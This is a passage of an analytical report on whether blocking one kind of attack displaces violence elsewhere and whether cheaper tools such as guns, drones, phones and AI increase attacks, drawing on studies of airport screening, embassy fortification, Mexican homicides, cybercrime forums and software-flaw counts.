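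After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, while kidnappings and assassinations rose. So did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage. Substitution theory predicts this, especially since kidnappings and barricade missions also give attackers hostages to bargain with. Enders and Sandler also found that incidents involving diplomats decreased, although airport metal detectors don't protect embassies. Criminologists call such an unplanned improvement a diffusion of benefits. This may be because hijackings and some attacks on diplomats were complements, so fewer of one meant fewer of the other.

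### Was the replacement one for one?

Enders makes a stronger claim, that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one. Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that the replacements were other complex operations, such as kidnappings, and that the total number of terrorist incidents did not change. If that is right, the searches changed only the form of terrorism.

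The best available check is *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review by the criminologists Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006). It averaged the results of five studies of airport security, including those by Landes and by Enders and his colleagues. The figures are changes in the number of events per period, usually a quarter.

| Outcome | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
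|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| All results combined | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |

The first two rows can't be added together, even though the fall in hijackings nearly matches the rise in other attacks. The figure of 6.75 is an average of separate estimates for assassinations, bombings, hostage-takings, incidents with deaths and several other outcomes. If these categories didn't overlap, an average rise of almost seven attacks in each would mean that the total rose by much more than hijackings fell. But they do overlap, since an assassination is also an incident with a death, so adding them up would count some attacks twice. At least one of the studies also used months instead of quarters. Lum and colleagues say that their averages are for illustration only.

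The combined figure also doesn't show whether total attacks rose or fell, because it averages effects on different outcomes. It is close to zero, but even if it measured the change in total attacks, its confidence interval would range from a net fall of almost three attacks per period to a net rise of one.

An unchanged total would not prove much either. Gaibulloev and Sandler's average of 358 transnational attacks a year for 1968–2001 is about 90 a quarter. If 6.25 hijackings a quarter had disappeared and nothing had replaced them, the total would have dropped by only 7 percent. Most of the other attacks were bombings, and their number could easily change by more than that for unrelated reasons, so a real reduction in terrorism could have gone unnoticed.

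The error could also go the other way, because ITERATE leaves out domestic terrorism. If a group that could no longer hijack planes began attacking targets at home, the database would show fewer attacks even though the group had only changed targets.

Lum and colleagues also report that incidents with deaths or injuries increased after the metal detectors were introduced, so terrorism may have become more harmful regardless of whether the total number of incidents changed. Together, these studies make a good case that terrorists replaced at least some of the prevented hijackings with other attacks, but they do not show that terrorists replaced them one for one.

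### Attacks moved outside the embassy walls

Embassies are a different case because attackers could keep the same target and change only the method. According to Enders and Sandler, fortification reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Bocchino explains that as embassies became harder to attack, terrorists went after the staff outside the grounds. Fortification didn't protect diplomats when they left the building, as their jobs required.

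Some attackers may also have changed targets. Enders and colleagues found that spending on US embassies had the intended effect but put diplomats from other countries at somewhat greater risk. The policy would have looked better to the US government than it was, because the added risk fell on other countries.

Attacking people instead of buildings can also be easier. Seizing an embassy usually takes a team that can control a building and negotiate for days, whereas one or two people can carry out a shooting in the street. Fortification may therefore have moved attackers to a simpler method that was more likely to end in a death. In an article by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler similarly thought that the shift from buildings to people might have meant fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

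The evidence on embassy fortification is weaker than the evidence on airports. Lum and colleagues averaged the results for embassies and the protection of diplomats and found a change of −0.45 events per period, with a confidence interval from −2.17 to 1.27. They concluded that these measures do not appear to have reduced attacks on the people and places they were meant to protect. Enders and his co-authors could still be right, because a fall in barricade missions and a rise in assassinations might well average out to nearly zero. But we would also expect an average near zero if fortification had no effect.

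For airports, Lum and colleagues found that every estimate showing a fall was for hijackings and every estimate showing a rise was for something else. They found no such pattern for embassies, where the timing is also harder to interpret. One study they reviewed dates the increase in embassy security to 1976, only a year before a United Nations convention on crimes against diplomats was introduced. The convention had no measurable effect, but the two changes were so close together that it is difficult to be sure which one mattered.

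### Tougher laws and the raid on Libya

Metal detectors and embassy walls made particular attacks harder. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration tried to deter terrorism of every kind by threatening to punish the people behind it. Congress passed two antiterrorism laws in 1984, and in April 1986 US aircraft bombed Libya after its involvement in an attack on a West Berlin discotheque. In principle, a threat that applies to every method should give terrorists no reason to switch methods.

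Enders and Sandler found that neither the laws nor the raid had a noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests. In the short run, the raid seems to have increased attacks. Enders and colleagues found a temporary rise in attacks on American and British targets, and Lum and colleagues estimated an average short-run rise of 15.3 events per period. The confidence interval is wide, from 3.5 to 27.2, but excludes zero.

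Most of this increase came from threats, incidents without casualties and miscellaneous bombings. These need little preparation, so groups that wanted to retaliate could do so quickly. The raid appears to have given them a stronger motive without taking away the means, and a stronger motive can outweigh a greater expected punishment. A 1997 study by Prunckun and Mohr suggested that the raid may have deterred attacks on US targets in the longer run, but Lum and colleagues left it out of their averages because its methods were not rigorous enough.

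### A small body of evidence

Lum and colleagues began with more than 20,000 publications on terrorism. Only 354 showed any sign of evaluating a counterterrorism policy, and only ten were at least moderately rigorous, which meant scoring roughly in the middle or higher on a five-point scale where randomised experiments score highest. Three were medical studies, on subjects such as smallpox vaccination, leaving seven.

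Those seven papers are less independent than they look. Four have Enders, Sandler or Cauley as an author, and five relied mainly on versions of the same chronologies. The evidence that terrorists replaced hijackings with other attacks comes from this small group of researchers and essentially one set of records. Their papers agree, but any gap or bias in those records would affect all of them.

The chronologies also cover only five years before the metal detectors, 1968 to 1972. Those were the worst years of the hijacking wave, so some decline was likely even without the detectors. Landes's data went back to 1961 and gave a better picture of the normal rate of hijackings, but they didn't include other kinds of attack.

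CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. It warns that four of the five studies behind the rating used data from between 1968 and 1988, and that the results may not apply to modern airport security. It also notes that the results do not cover measures introduced after 2001.

Worldwide totals are weak evidence of substitution, because a rise in kidnappings after 1973 could have come from groups that had never hijacked a plane. Tracking the groups that had attacked aviation before the searches began is more informative. If their kidnappings and bombings increased as their hijackings fell, they were probably substituting. If their other attacks fell as well, the metal detectors did more good than one would infer from the number of hijackings alone.

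## How often does blocking one kind of attack displace it elsewhere?

Since the studies of metal detectors and embassies, researchers have looked in other settings for displacement, in which blocked violence reappears in another place, target, time or method. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler call it the main drawback of defensive measures. A simple rate expresses how complete it is:

displacement rate = additional attacks elsewhere ÷ attacks prevented

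A displacement rate of 100 percent means the defence changed only the form of violence, and a rate of 0 percent means no other attacks replaced the ones it prevented. A negative rate means other attacks fell too, which is called a diffusion of benefits. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, metal detectors prevented just over 12 hijackings a quarter but led to about four more hostage-takings of other kinds at first, and just over five later. Counting only hostage-takings, that is a displacement rate of about a third at first and a little over 40 percent later.

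The displacement rate depends heavily on what you count. In the invented example of a group with two kinds of attack, doubling the cost of complex attacks prevented 0.87 of them a year and added 2.13 simple ones. Displacement was 246 percent measured in attacks but only 25 percent measured in deaths, because each complex attack killed ten people and each simple one killed one.

### From officials to the public

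Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, sorted transnational attacks by type of target: officials, the military, businesses or private parties (ordinary members of the public). They used a changepoint model to estimate how many times attacks on each type of target shifted from one pattern to another, and when.

As governments fortified other targets, private parties became terrorists' preferred target. Authorities also got better at stopping attacks on officials and soldiers, which gave terrorists a reason to attack businesses and the public instead. In the most recent years of the data, attackers increasingly favoured people over property for all four types of target.

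This fits the idea that protecting some people puts others at risk, but fortification wasn't the only change. Brandt and Sandler also link the breaks to the start of state sponsorship and the growing dominance of religious fundamentalists, and note that terrorists were seeking greater carnage. A group that wants carnage might choose a crowd over an embassy even if the embassy were unguarded.

The model also assumes that the number of attacks varies no more than it would if they occurred independently at a steady rate. Terrorist attacks often come in bursts, so the model may identify a burst as a lasting change or get the date of a change wrong. And because it uses totals for each type of target, it can't measure what share of blocked attacks moved.

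### Where attacks went after September 11

After September 2001, the United States and other rich countries spent heavily on security at home, which could have led terrorists to attack poorer countries instead. Enders and Sandler (2005) tested this in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, using ITERATE's records of more than 12,500 transnational attacks from 1968 to 2003. They estimated temporary and permanent changes after September 11 with the same kind of equation used to study metal detectors. They also accounted for the rise of fundamentalist terrorism from late 1979 and the end of the Cold War.

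They found no general shift from rich countries to poor ones. The share of attacks in low-income countries fell from 74 percent in the nine quarters before September 11 to 57 percent in the nine quarters after. The exception was attacks on American targets that killed or injured someone. These rose from 2.6 to 9.4 a quarter, and 4.8 of the 6.8 additional attacks were in low-income countries.

The geography of terrorism changed more clearly. The table shows the average number of transnational attacks per quarter.

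| Region | Nine quarters before | Nine quarters after |
|---|---|---|
| Western Hemisphere | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| Africa (excluding the north) | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Europe | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Asia | 7.8 | 13.0 |

Enders and Sandler conclude that attacks on American targets moved from the Western Hemisphere and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, where terrorists had more support and didn't have to cross well-guarded borders.

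The study's main weakness is that it has no measure of security. Enders and Sandler had no data on homeland security spending apart from a few years of American figures, so they used the date of the attacks as a proxy. (In 2019 Gaibulloev and Sandler wrote that researchers still had to infer displacement in this way.) But the United States also invaded Afghanistan and Iraq within two years of September 11. The invasions gave people in the region new reasons to attack Americans and put many more Americans within reach, so some of the additional attacks were probably new violence rather than displaced attacks.

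It is also unlikely that most of these attacks moved from the United States. Before September 11, all high-income countries together averaged 1.8 attacks a quarter on American targets, yet attacks on American targets in the Western Hemisphere fell by 5.9 a quarter. At least four of those must therefore have disappeared from poorer countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, which were not leading the spending on homeland security. Better security may still have diverted attacks that terrorists would otherwise have planned for the United States after 2001, but nobody can count those.

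Enders and Sandler also give two reasons why fortifying a country might not push attacks abroad. Terrorists may value a target so highly that they attack it even when doing so becomes harder, and a successful attack can be worth more to them if the country has tried to look impregnable.

### Screening travellers at borders

In 2005 Interpol, the international police organisation, introduced two systems, MIND and FIND, that let border officials check a passport within seconds against databases of suspected terrorists, fugitives, and lost or stolen documents. Countries joined at different times, so the economists Javier Gardeazabal and Todd Sandler could compare countries that used the systems with those that didn't.

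The economists counted a country as a user only if it made at least 1,000 searches a year, because many countries were connected but rarely searched. In March 2014, for example, two passengers boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 with stolen passports that nobody had screened, although Malaysia had been connected since 2007. To make the comparison fairer, the economists matched users with non-users that had similar incomes, populations, levels of democracy and histories of terrorism. They also separately tracked the same countries over several years.

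All versions of the study found fewer transnational attacks in countries that used the systems, but the estimated reduction varied widely. Gardeazabal and Sandler (2013), in *INTERPOL’s MIND/FIND network in curbing transnational terrorism*, put it at 39 percent for 2008. Gardeazabal and Sandler (2014), in *INTERPOL’s surveillance network in curbing transnational terrorism*, put it at about 60 percent for 2008–2011. In the 2015 journal version, the estimate was about 30 percent, or 0.5 fewer attacks a year per 100 million people. For a country with France's population, that is one attack prevented every three years.

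Displacement could make these estimates too high. Suppose users and non-users would each have had 100 attacks, but screening shifts 20 attacks from users to non-users. Users then have 80 attacks and non-users have 120. If we compared the two groups, screening would appear to have reduced attacks by a third, even though the total is still 200.

Screening could also protect countries that don't use it, since many international travellers pass through a few large airports. Suppose countries with screening and countries without it would each have had 100 attacks, and screening prevented 20 in each group. Comparing the groups would show no effect, even though the total had fallen by 40. Gardeazabal and Sandler discuss both possibilities and say there is no easy way to tell which is stronger.

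The researchers suspect that non-users became better protected over time. In one set of matched comparisons, the estimated reduction shrank from 63 percent in 2008 to 8 percent in 2011, when Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which both have major hub airports, connected to the systems. But as more countries connected, fewer similar non-users remained for comparison, and a more flexible model gave a much larger reduction for 2011.

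The study also leaves out domestic terrorism. Someone who can't cross a border may attack at home instead, which Gardeazabal and Sandler mention as a possible drawback of the systems. So the study is decent evidence that border screening protects the countries that use it, but it provides little evidence about whether screening reduces attacks worldwide.

If attacks move to less protected countries, each country benefits from being harder to attack than its neighbours. Gaibulloev and Sandler argue that this leads targeted countries to spend more on defence than is best for them as a group.

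### Attacks that move in time

Few studies measure displacement directly. A 2023 survey of the research, *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, found 70 studies, only one of which measured displacement or diffusion of benefits.

In a 2016 study described by Gaibulloev and Sandler, Johnston and Sarbahi compared districts of Pakistan week by week to see whether American drone strikes displaced terrorist attacks. They found fewer attacks and casualties in the week of a strike, and no increase in attacks in neighbouring areas. This fits Enders's view that weakening a group reduces its attacks of every type.

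But a week with few attacks may only mean that a group has postponed them. Another study of drone strikes in Pakistan, by Jaeger and Siddique, found that attacks rose in the first week after a successful strike and fell in the second, which suggests that some groups brought attacks forward. This also seems to explain the temporary rise in attacks after the 1986 raid on Libya. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, terrorists attacked sooner than planned to show their outrage and then had to rebuild their resources. A study of only the first few weeks after the raid would have found a large increase and missed the decrease a few months later.

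### Is terrorism replacing civil war?

Violence can also change form on a larger scale. Some writers argue that terrorism is replacing conventional war, in which case a decline in war would not mean the world was becoming less violent. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) examines this claim using data on terrorist attacks from the Global Terrorism Database and on civil wars from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records a conflict when fighting between a government and an armed group kills at least 25 people in a year.

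Most of the increase in terrorist attacks after the mid-2000s was in countries that already had a civil war. These countries have mostly accounted for more than half of attacks since the 1980s, and their share rose above 80 percent after the invasion of Iraq. Countries without a civil war had no comparable rise in attacks, which they should have had if groups were replacing war with terrorism.

Gleditsch and colleagues also found that terrorism rose slightly in the year before a war began, was far higher during the war and declined after it ended. Groups do not seem to switch to terrorism when a war ends.

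For the years up to 2011, terrorist attacks and battles could also be matched to particular groups. Counting each group once per year, groups at war carried out no recorded terrorist attacks in just over 45 percent of cases. But most groups appeared in both datasets, and those that fought more battles also tended to carry out more terrorist attacks. Terrorist attacks made up a growing share of these groups' activity after 2003, though the share had been even higher around 1990.

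Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that terrorism and civil war look more like complements than strict substitutes. For example, the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, sent suicide bombers to the capital while fighting a conventional war in the north. The bombings forced the government to divert effort from the front.

A more intense war could also explain the pattern by increasing both battles and terrorist attacks without either helping the other, and Gleditsch and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The link is also much weaker for deaths, and the groups with the most battle deaths in a year killed fewer people in terrorist attacks. Some of the overlap may come from the databases, because it is often hard to say whether an attack during a war is terrorism. A stricter definition did not change the share of attacks in countries at war, but it can't remove the problem entirely.

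Some of the evidence looks like ordinary substitution. Rebels became much weaker after 2001, falling on average from over 0.20 soldiers for each government soldier to under 0.1. Weak rebels tend to use more terrorism, presumably because they can't win battles. Gleditsch and colleagues estimate that this change alone would have added about 300 terrorist attacks between 2000 and 2011. They also cite research showing that rebels turn to terrorism after losing on the battlefield. So a group that uses both battles and terrorism may still shift towards terrorism when fighting becomes harder.

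These findings count against the claim that violence only changes form. If terrorism and war were strict substitutes, every war that ended would lead to more terrorism, and the data show the opposite. If they are complements, cheaper terrorist attacks could lead to more fighting. This is a prediction from theory, because the study didn't observe what happened when the cost of either one changed.

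### What crime research adds

Criminologists have studied displacement far more often, because ordinary crimes are common enough to count street by street. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder with measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Of the 574 observations of possible side effects in those evaluations, 26 percent showed displacement and 27 percent showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond what the measures targeted.

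The 26 percent figure is how often researchers found any displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved. In thirteen of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the number of crimes that moved to other areas with the number prevented. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

Displacement can still be large. In *Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers* (2019), Getmansky, Grossman and Wright studied car theft in Israel while the government was building a barrier along the West Bank. Thieves had been smuggling stolen cars across the boundary. Thefts fell sharply in towns the barrier protected but rose substantially in towns it had not yet reached.

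Displacement may be more likely with terrorists than with thieves. A thief wants money and will give up if stealing becomes more trouble than it is worth, perhaps because a job pays better, but few jobs offer what a committed terrorist wants. A terrorist group may also need only one or two attacks a year to stay in the news, so it can spend months looking for another target, possibly in another country. A study that looked for displacement only in the surrounding streets would miss such a move.

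On the other hand, money is much the same to a burglar wherever it comes from, while a terrorist may care a great deal about who the victims are. Someone with a grudge against a particular institution may see no point in attacking a different one. The crimes also differ in severity. Preventing ten burglaries clearly helps even if it leads to three elsewhere, but preventing ten attacks may make things worse if it leads to three deadlier ones. Crime research gives us good reason to doubt that displacement is always complete, but we can't simply apply its numbers to terrorism.

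### When displacement is large

An attacker whose first choice is blocked is left with options that seemed less attractive before. These may take more money or effort, be more likely to fail, or achieve less, and some attackers will decide they aren't worth pursuing. This is a general reason to expect displacement to be incomplete.

Displacement is likely to be large when attackers have a close alternative. An Israeli car thief could drive to the next town that had no barrier. Kidnapping was a close alternative for groups that hijacked planes to bargain, but not for hijackers who wanted a flight to Cuba. A defence that leaves a similar target nearby unprotected will therefore displace more attacks than one that protects all targets of that kind.

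A blocked attack is more likely to be displaced when a group is behind it, because a group can retrain its members, move them to another country or wait for a better opportunity. A lone attacker who has spent months preparing one plan may not have the skills or the nerve to start again. But being alone hardly limits displacement when the attack is simple. Someone who plans to attack a crowd with a knife can walk from a guarded entrance to an unguarded one.

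The motive also has to last long enough for the attacker to find another method. A separatist movement can keep its aims for decades, so a delay may achieve little. But if a teenager wants to copy an attack that was in the news last week, a delay of a few months may prevent the attempt.

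## What happened when weapons and tools became cheaper?

Metal detectors, embassy walls and border checks all made attacks harder. AI is expected to make them easier, so cases where attacks became easier are a closer match. There are fewer good studies of these cases because most technologies get cheaper gradually and for everyone at once, whereas governments usually introduce defences on a known date. A US gun law is a useful exception because it expired on a date that Congress had set ten years earlier.

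### Assault weapons and killings in Mexico

In September 1994 the United States restricted the manufacture, sale and possession of many military-style semi-automatic guns. The ban lapsed in September 2004, and these guns became legal to buy in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. California kept its own ban, which dated from 1989. The guns therefore became easier to get for Mexicans living near Texas, while little changed for those near California. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, used this difference to test whether easier access to guns leads to more killing.

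Mexico had only one legal gun shop, which the defence ministry ran, so drug cartels got most of their weapons from the United States. Smuggled guns cost more the further they travelled. A handgun that cost $125 in San Diego sold for three times as much just across the border in Tijuana and for $500 or more further south. After the ban lapsed, gun sales rose by about 15 percent in the three states without a ban of their own and by 5 percent in California.

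Dube and colleagues compared 106 municipios (Mexican municipalities) within 100 miles of a border crossing, from 2002 to 2006. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

log(expected homicides) = local level + year effect + θ × closeness × after 2004 + other factors

Closeness is proximity to a crossing outside California, in thousands of miles, and θ measures how much more homicides rose in closer places after the ban lapsed. The estimate of θ is 4.7. Being 100 miles closer adds 0.47 to the logarithm, and e^0.47 is about 1.6, a 60 percent increase in homicides. The average municipio was 57 miles from the border, with a predicted increase of 26 percent. The area had 1,153 homicides a year after the change. Without a 26 percent increase it would have had about 915, so the lapse of the ban led to roughly 238 additional deaths a year.

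Other versions of the calculation give different totals.

| Version | Additional homicides a year | Of which with guns |
|---|---|---|
| Border municipios, simple before-and-after comparison | 160 | 123 |
| Border municipios, statistical model | 181 | 132 |
| The same, adjusted for income, migration and the drug trade | 270 | 224 |
| All municipios within 100 miles, adjusted | 238 | 235 |
| All municipios within 100 miles, quarterly data, longer-term effect | 330 | 248 |

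An early draft gave a lower figure, at least 158, according to NYU DRI's *Are Lax US Gun Laws Spilling Violence into Mexico?* (2011). Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of method. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main estimate, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 60 to about 410 additional deaths a year.

Non-gun homicides didn't fall, as they would have if killers had only switched from knives to rifles, so easier access to guns seems to have increased the total number of killings. This is the best evidence so far that lower costs can produce more violence and not just a different kind. But Dube and colleagues counted deaths, not attacks, so we can't tell whether gunfights became more common or more deadly.

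The new guns seem to have gone mainly to existing criminal organisations. Mexican soldiers seized more rifles near the three states, especially in seizures of several at once, but they did not seize more handguns. Killings also rose most among young men with little schooling, the group most likely to work for a cartel. This looks more like a scale effect, with existing attackers doing more, than like new ones joining in.

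The evidence that the ban's end caused the rise in homicides is fairly strong. Homicides rose within a quarter of the ban's end and had not been rising faster near the three states beforehand. The main weakness is that only three of the 38 municipios on the border itself adjoin California, so the comparison relies heavily on a few places. Cartels were also fighting over border crossings in these years, and if that fighting had escalated near Texas in late 2004, the data would look much the same. Dube and colleagues adjusted for drug seizures and found similar results when they left out the municipios closest to each of the three states in turn, which makes it less likely that cartel fighting explains the rise.

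### Why the same guns did more harm in some places

The effect depended heavily on local politics. For decades, mayors from Mexico's dominant party, the PRI, had taken bribes to leave particular cartels alone. When other parties began to win elections, these arrangements broke down because a cartel could no longer be sure who would be in office and its rivals saw a chance to move in.

Cheaper weapons led to far more killing where electoral competition gave people new reasons to fight. Dube and colleagues measured competition by the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Two equal parties give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90 to 10 percent split gives about 1.2. The model predicts 118 additional homicides a year if every municipio had had average competition, and 444 if competition had been one standard deviation higher. The gap was even larger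 in areas with a lot of drug trafficking.

When the ban made guns harder to get in 1994, homicides did not fall measurably in the parts of Mexico where they later rose. The estimate is imprecise, but it just about rules out a fall as large as the later rise. Dube and colleagues think this is partly because there was less political competition in the early 1990s. Guns also last for years, so stopping new sales leaves the existing stock in place, whereas lifting a ban can add to it quickly. Open-weight AI models are durable in the same way, because a developer who stops distributing one can't recall the copies already downloaded.

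Studies of the 1994 ban's effect on crime in the United States found small or mixed results. The Mexican estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much violence would rise elsewhere, especially where cartels are not at war.

### Why only some groups took up suicide bombing

A method can also become easier to adopt once someone else has shown that it works. After Hezbollah's attacks in Lebanon in the early 1980s, other armed groups knew that a suicide bombing could do great damage for little money. Yet many never tried it, including the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque separatists of ETA, which both had long experience with other kinds of bombing.

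In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguished between the money a new method costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Suicide bombing costs little money, but a group needs recruits who will agree to die and leaders willing to sacrifice them. Members of established groups have also had years to develop skills in other methods. Horowitz found that older groups were less likely to adopt suicide bombing and that groups with links to earlier adopters were more likely to.

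The evidence on links between groups is hard to interpret, because a group that already wanted to use suicide bombing might have sought out allies who could teach it how. A group's age may also partly reflect its ideology, or its dependence on supporters who would be appalled by suicide bombing. Horowitz studied which groups adopted the method, not whether they became more violent overall. A group that sends suicide bombers may carry out fewer attacks of other kinds.

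Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that attackers will use whatever is cheap and effective. If it holds for AI, new groups and individuals without settled habits would be the first to adopt the technology. A chatbot could supply some of the knowledge that groups once got from allies, but probably not the practice or the personal trust.

### Cartel drones

Commercial drones have given criminal groups a cheap way to attack from the air. In Mexico, cartels carried out only 5 recorded drone attacks in 2020. The count was 107 the next year and 233 the year after that, and the first six months of 2023 added another 260. These figures come from Kempkey and colleagues, who appear to have taken them from a 2025 article by Henry Ziemer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If attacks continued at the same rate in the second half of 2023, that year's total was more than double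 the total for 2022. Some of the early growth may only mean that soldiers and reporters had started to recognise and record such attacks.

Killings in Mexico did not rise along with drone attacks. The national statistics agency counted nearly 37,000 homicides in 2020 and about 32,000 in 2023. But national totals are too crude to show whether drones increased violence or only changed its form. Even if every drone attack in 2022 had killed someone, those deaths would have made up less than 1 percent of the year's homicides. Drones could have increased killings where cartels used them while killings fell elsewhere for unrelated reasons.

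A better test would compare areas that cartel drones reached early with similar areas that they reached late, as Dube and colleagues did with guns. It would also count shootings, to see whether cartels were replacing gunmen with drones or using both. The figures show that cartels adopted a cheap new method very quickly, but without such a study they don't show how it affected total violence.

Cheap hardware hasn't removed the need for skill. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly drones in combat. The reports came after the growth in attacks, so the training they describe can't explain that growth. But if the reports are accurate, cartels that could already buy drones still thought it was worth sending people to a war to practice.

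### Mobile phones

Mobile phones are a closer parallel to AI than guns are, because phones are useful to almost everyone. They help attackers coordinate, but they also help neighbours report the attackers. Two well-known studies of phones and violence reached opposite conclusions.

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared phone coverage with later violence between organised groups. Squares with coverage were more likely to have violence, even after they accounted for differences such as population and wealth. They argued that phones make it easier for group members to coordinate and for leaders to keep track of them.

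Phone companies don't choose where to build at random, and the places they choose may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. The violence data also came largely from the news, and journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if a witness can phone someone. Nils Weidmann later compared news-based records with military ones in Afghanistan and found that attacks were more likely to make the news in places with phone coverage. Some of the apparent increase in violence in Africa may therefore have come from better reporting, though this doesn't show that all of it did.

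In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Weidmann found the opposite in Iraq, where insurgent violence fell as the mobile network expanded from 2004 to 2009, both across whole districts and around particular towers. Better reporting can't easily explain the fall, because more phone coverage should have made news reports of attacks more common. The researchers looked at changes in the same places over time, so lasting differences between safe and dangerous areas can't account for the result either. But companies might have preferred to build where security was already improving, which would exaggerate the effect.

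Shapiro and Weidmann attribute the fall mainly to tip-offs. Phones let people report insurgents from home instead of visiting a police station or stopping a patrol, where others might see them and take revenge. Phones also let the authorities intercept calls and locate callers. Insurgents could coordinate better too, but in Iraq this advantage seems to have been smaller. From 2008 the Taliban pressed Afghan phone companies to switch off their towers at night, which suggests that they also thought phones helped their enemies more.

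Both findings could be right, because tip-offs reduce violence only if people want to inform on the attackers and someone can act on the information. The United States had a large army and extensive surveillance equipment in Iraq. Many African governments had neither, and a villager who distrusts the army may not call it. In those conditions, a phone network could help armed groups organise without putting them in much more danger.

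Phones can make an attack easier to organise but also make the attacker more likely to be caught, and so can an AI service that a company monitors. But the most important effect of phones in Iraq was to give neighbours a new way to report someone, and AI doesn't do that.

### Cybercrime

Cybercrime is not violent, but many criminals already use AI for it, and they discuss their work in public. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how members of underground forums were using AI. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025 that might concern AI. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later added a smaller sample up to July 2026.

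Researchers studying cybercrime forums found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had helped beginners become cybercriminals. Members who could already program used chatbots to save time, much as they had used search engines. Beginners got more from ready-made tools, which were already cheap or free and needed little skill. They also wanted company and status in the community, which a chatbot could not provide. AI coding became common on the forums in early 2026, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful.

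AI made more difference in businesses that depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, more output did not reliably bring in more money. Scammers complained that the market was saturated and people had become more suspicious, and some thought potential victims were turning to chatbots for romance instead. Competition for the same victims reduces what a scammer earns, but it may not limit violence in the same way, because a terrorist does not need victims to pay.

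A second study supports the same conclusion. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the activity on a fraud forum into six stages and finds that discussion of AI is concentrated in the early ones, such as building skills. Only 8 of more than 1,000 mentions concerned the stages in which criminals carry out a fraud and collect the money. If AI helps mostly with preparation, its effect on the number of completed crimes depends on how much the difficulty of preparing was holding criminals back.

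Both studies rely on what people say in forums. Hughes and colleagues point out that their data leave out closed groups and more serious criminals, and that people with a profitable technique may keep quiet about it. They argue that a major breakthrough would probably still have led someone to sell tools or lessons, and they found no such market. Their data end in mid-2026, and AI models have improved since.

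### Twice as many software flaws

AI has also made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It says the share of flaws that attackers have used has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

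Even if the share of flaws used by attackers had stayed at 1.4 percent, the number used would have doubled along with the total, from 674 of 48,150 to 1,403 of 100,222.

The share of flaws known to be exploited has been falling, so the increase is smaller. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. It was 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The table shows how both counts have grown.

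| Comparison | Published flaws | Flaws newly listed as exploited |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 and previous six months (VulnCheck) | +45% | +10% |
| Autumn 2026 and a year earlier (Cisco Talos) | +105% | +37% |

The second row comes from Cisco's security research unit and uses the US government's list of exploited flaws, as reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). In both rows, exploitation rose much more slowly than discovery, so finding flaws was probably not the main limit on attackers. Cheaper discovery also helps defenders, who can repair a flaw before anyone uses it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews arguments on both sides and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyber conflict.

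The gap could still narrow, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Many of the flaws published in 2026 may yet appear on these lists. Garrity found that the median delay between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

The ratio is also a weak measure. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now register them, which would lower the exploited share even if attackers had changed nothing. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately omits the ratio for this reason. An exploited flaw is counted only once, whether criminals have used it against one company or ten thousand, so the number of exploited flaws could stay flat while attacks rose sharply.

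## Is cost what holds attackers back?

Making one part of an attack cheaper or easier leads to more attacks only if that part was holding attackers back. Computer criminals probably already had enough software flaws to exploit, and violent attackers may not be limited by a lack of money or know-how.

In the simplest model, the scarcest resource sets the limit:

attacks possible = smallest of (money ÷ money per attack, skilled days ÷ skilled days per attack, people ÷ people per attack)

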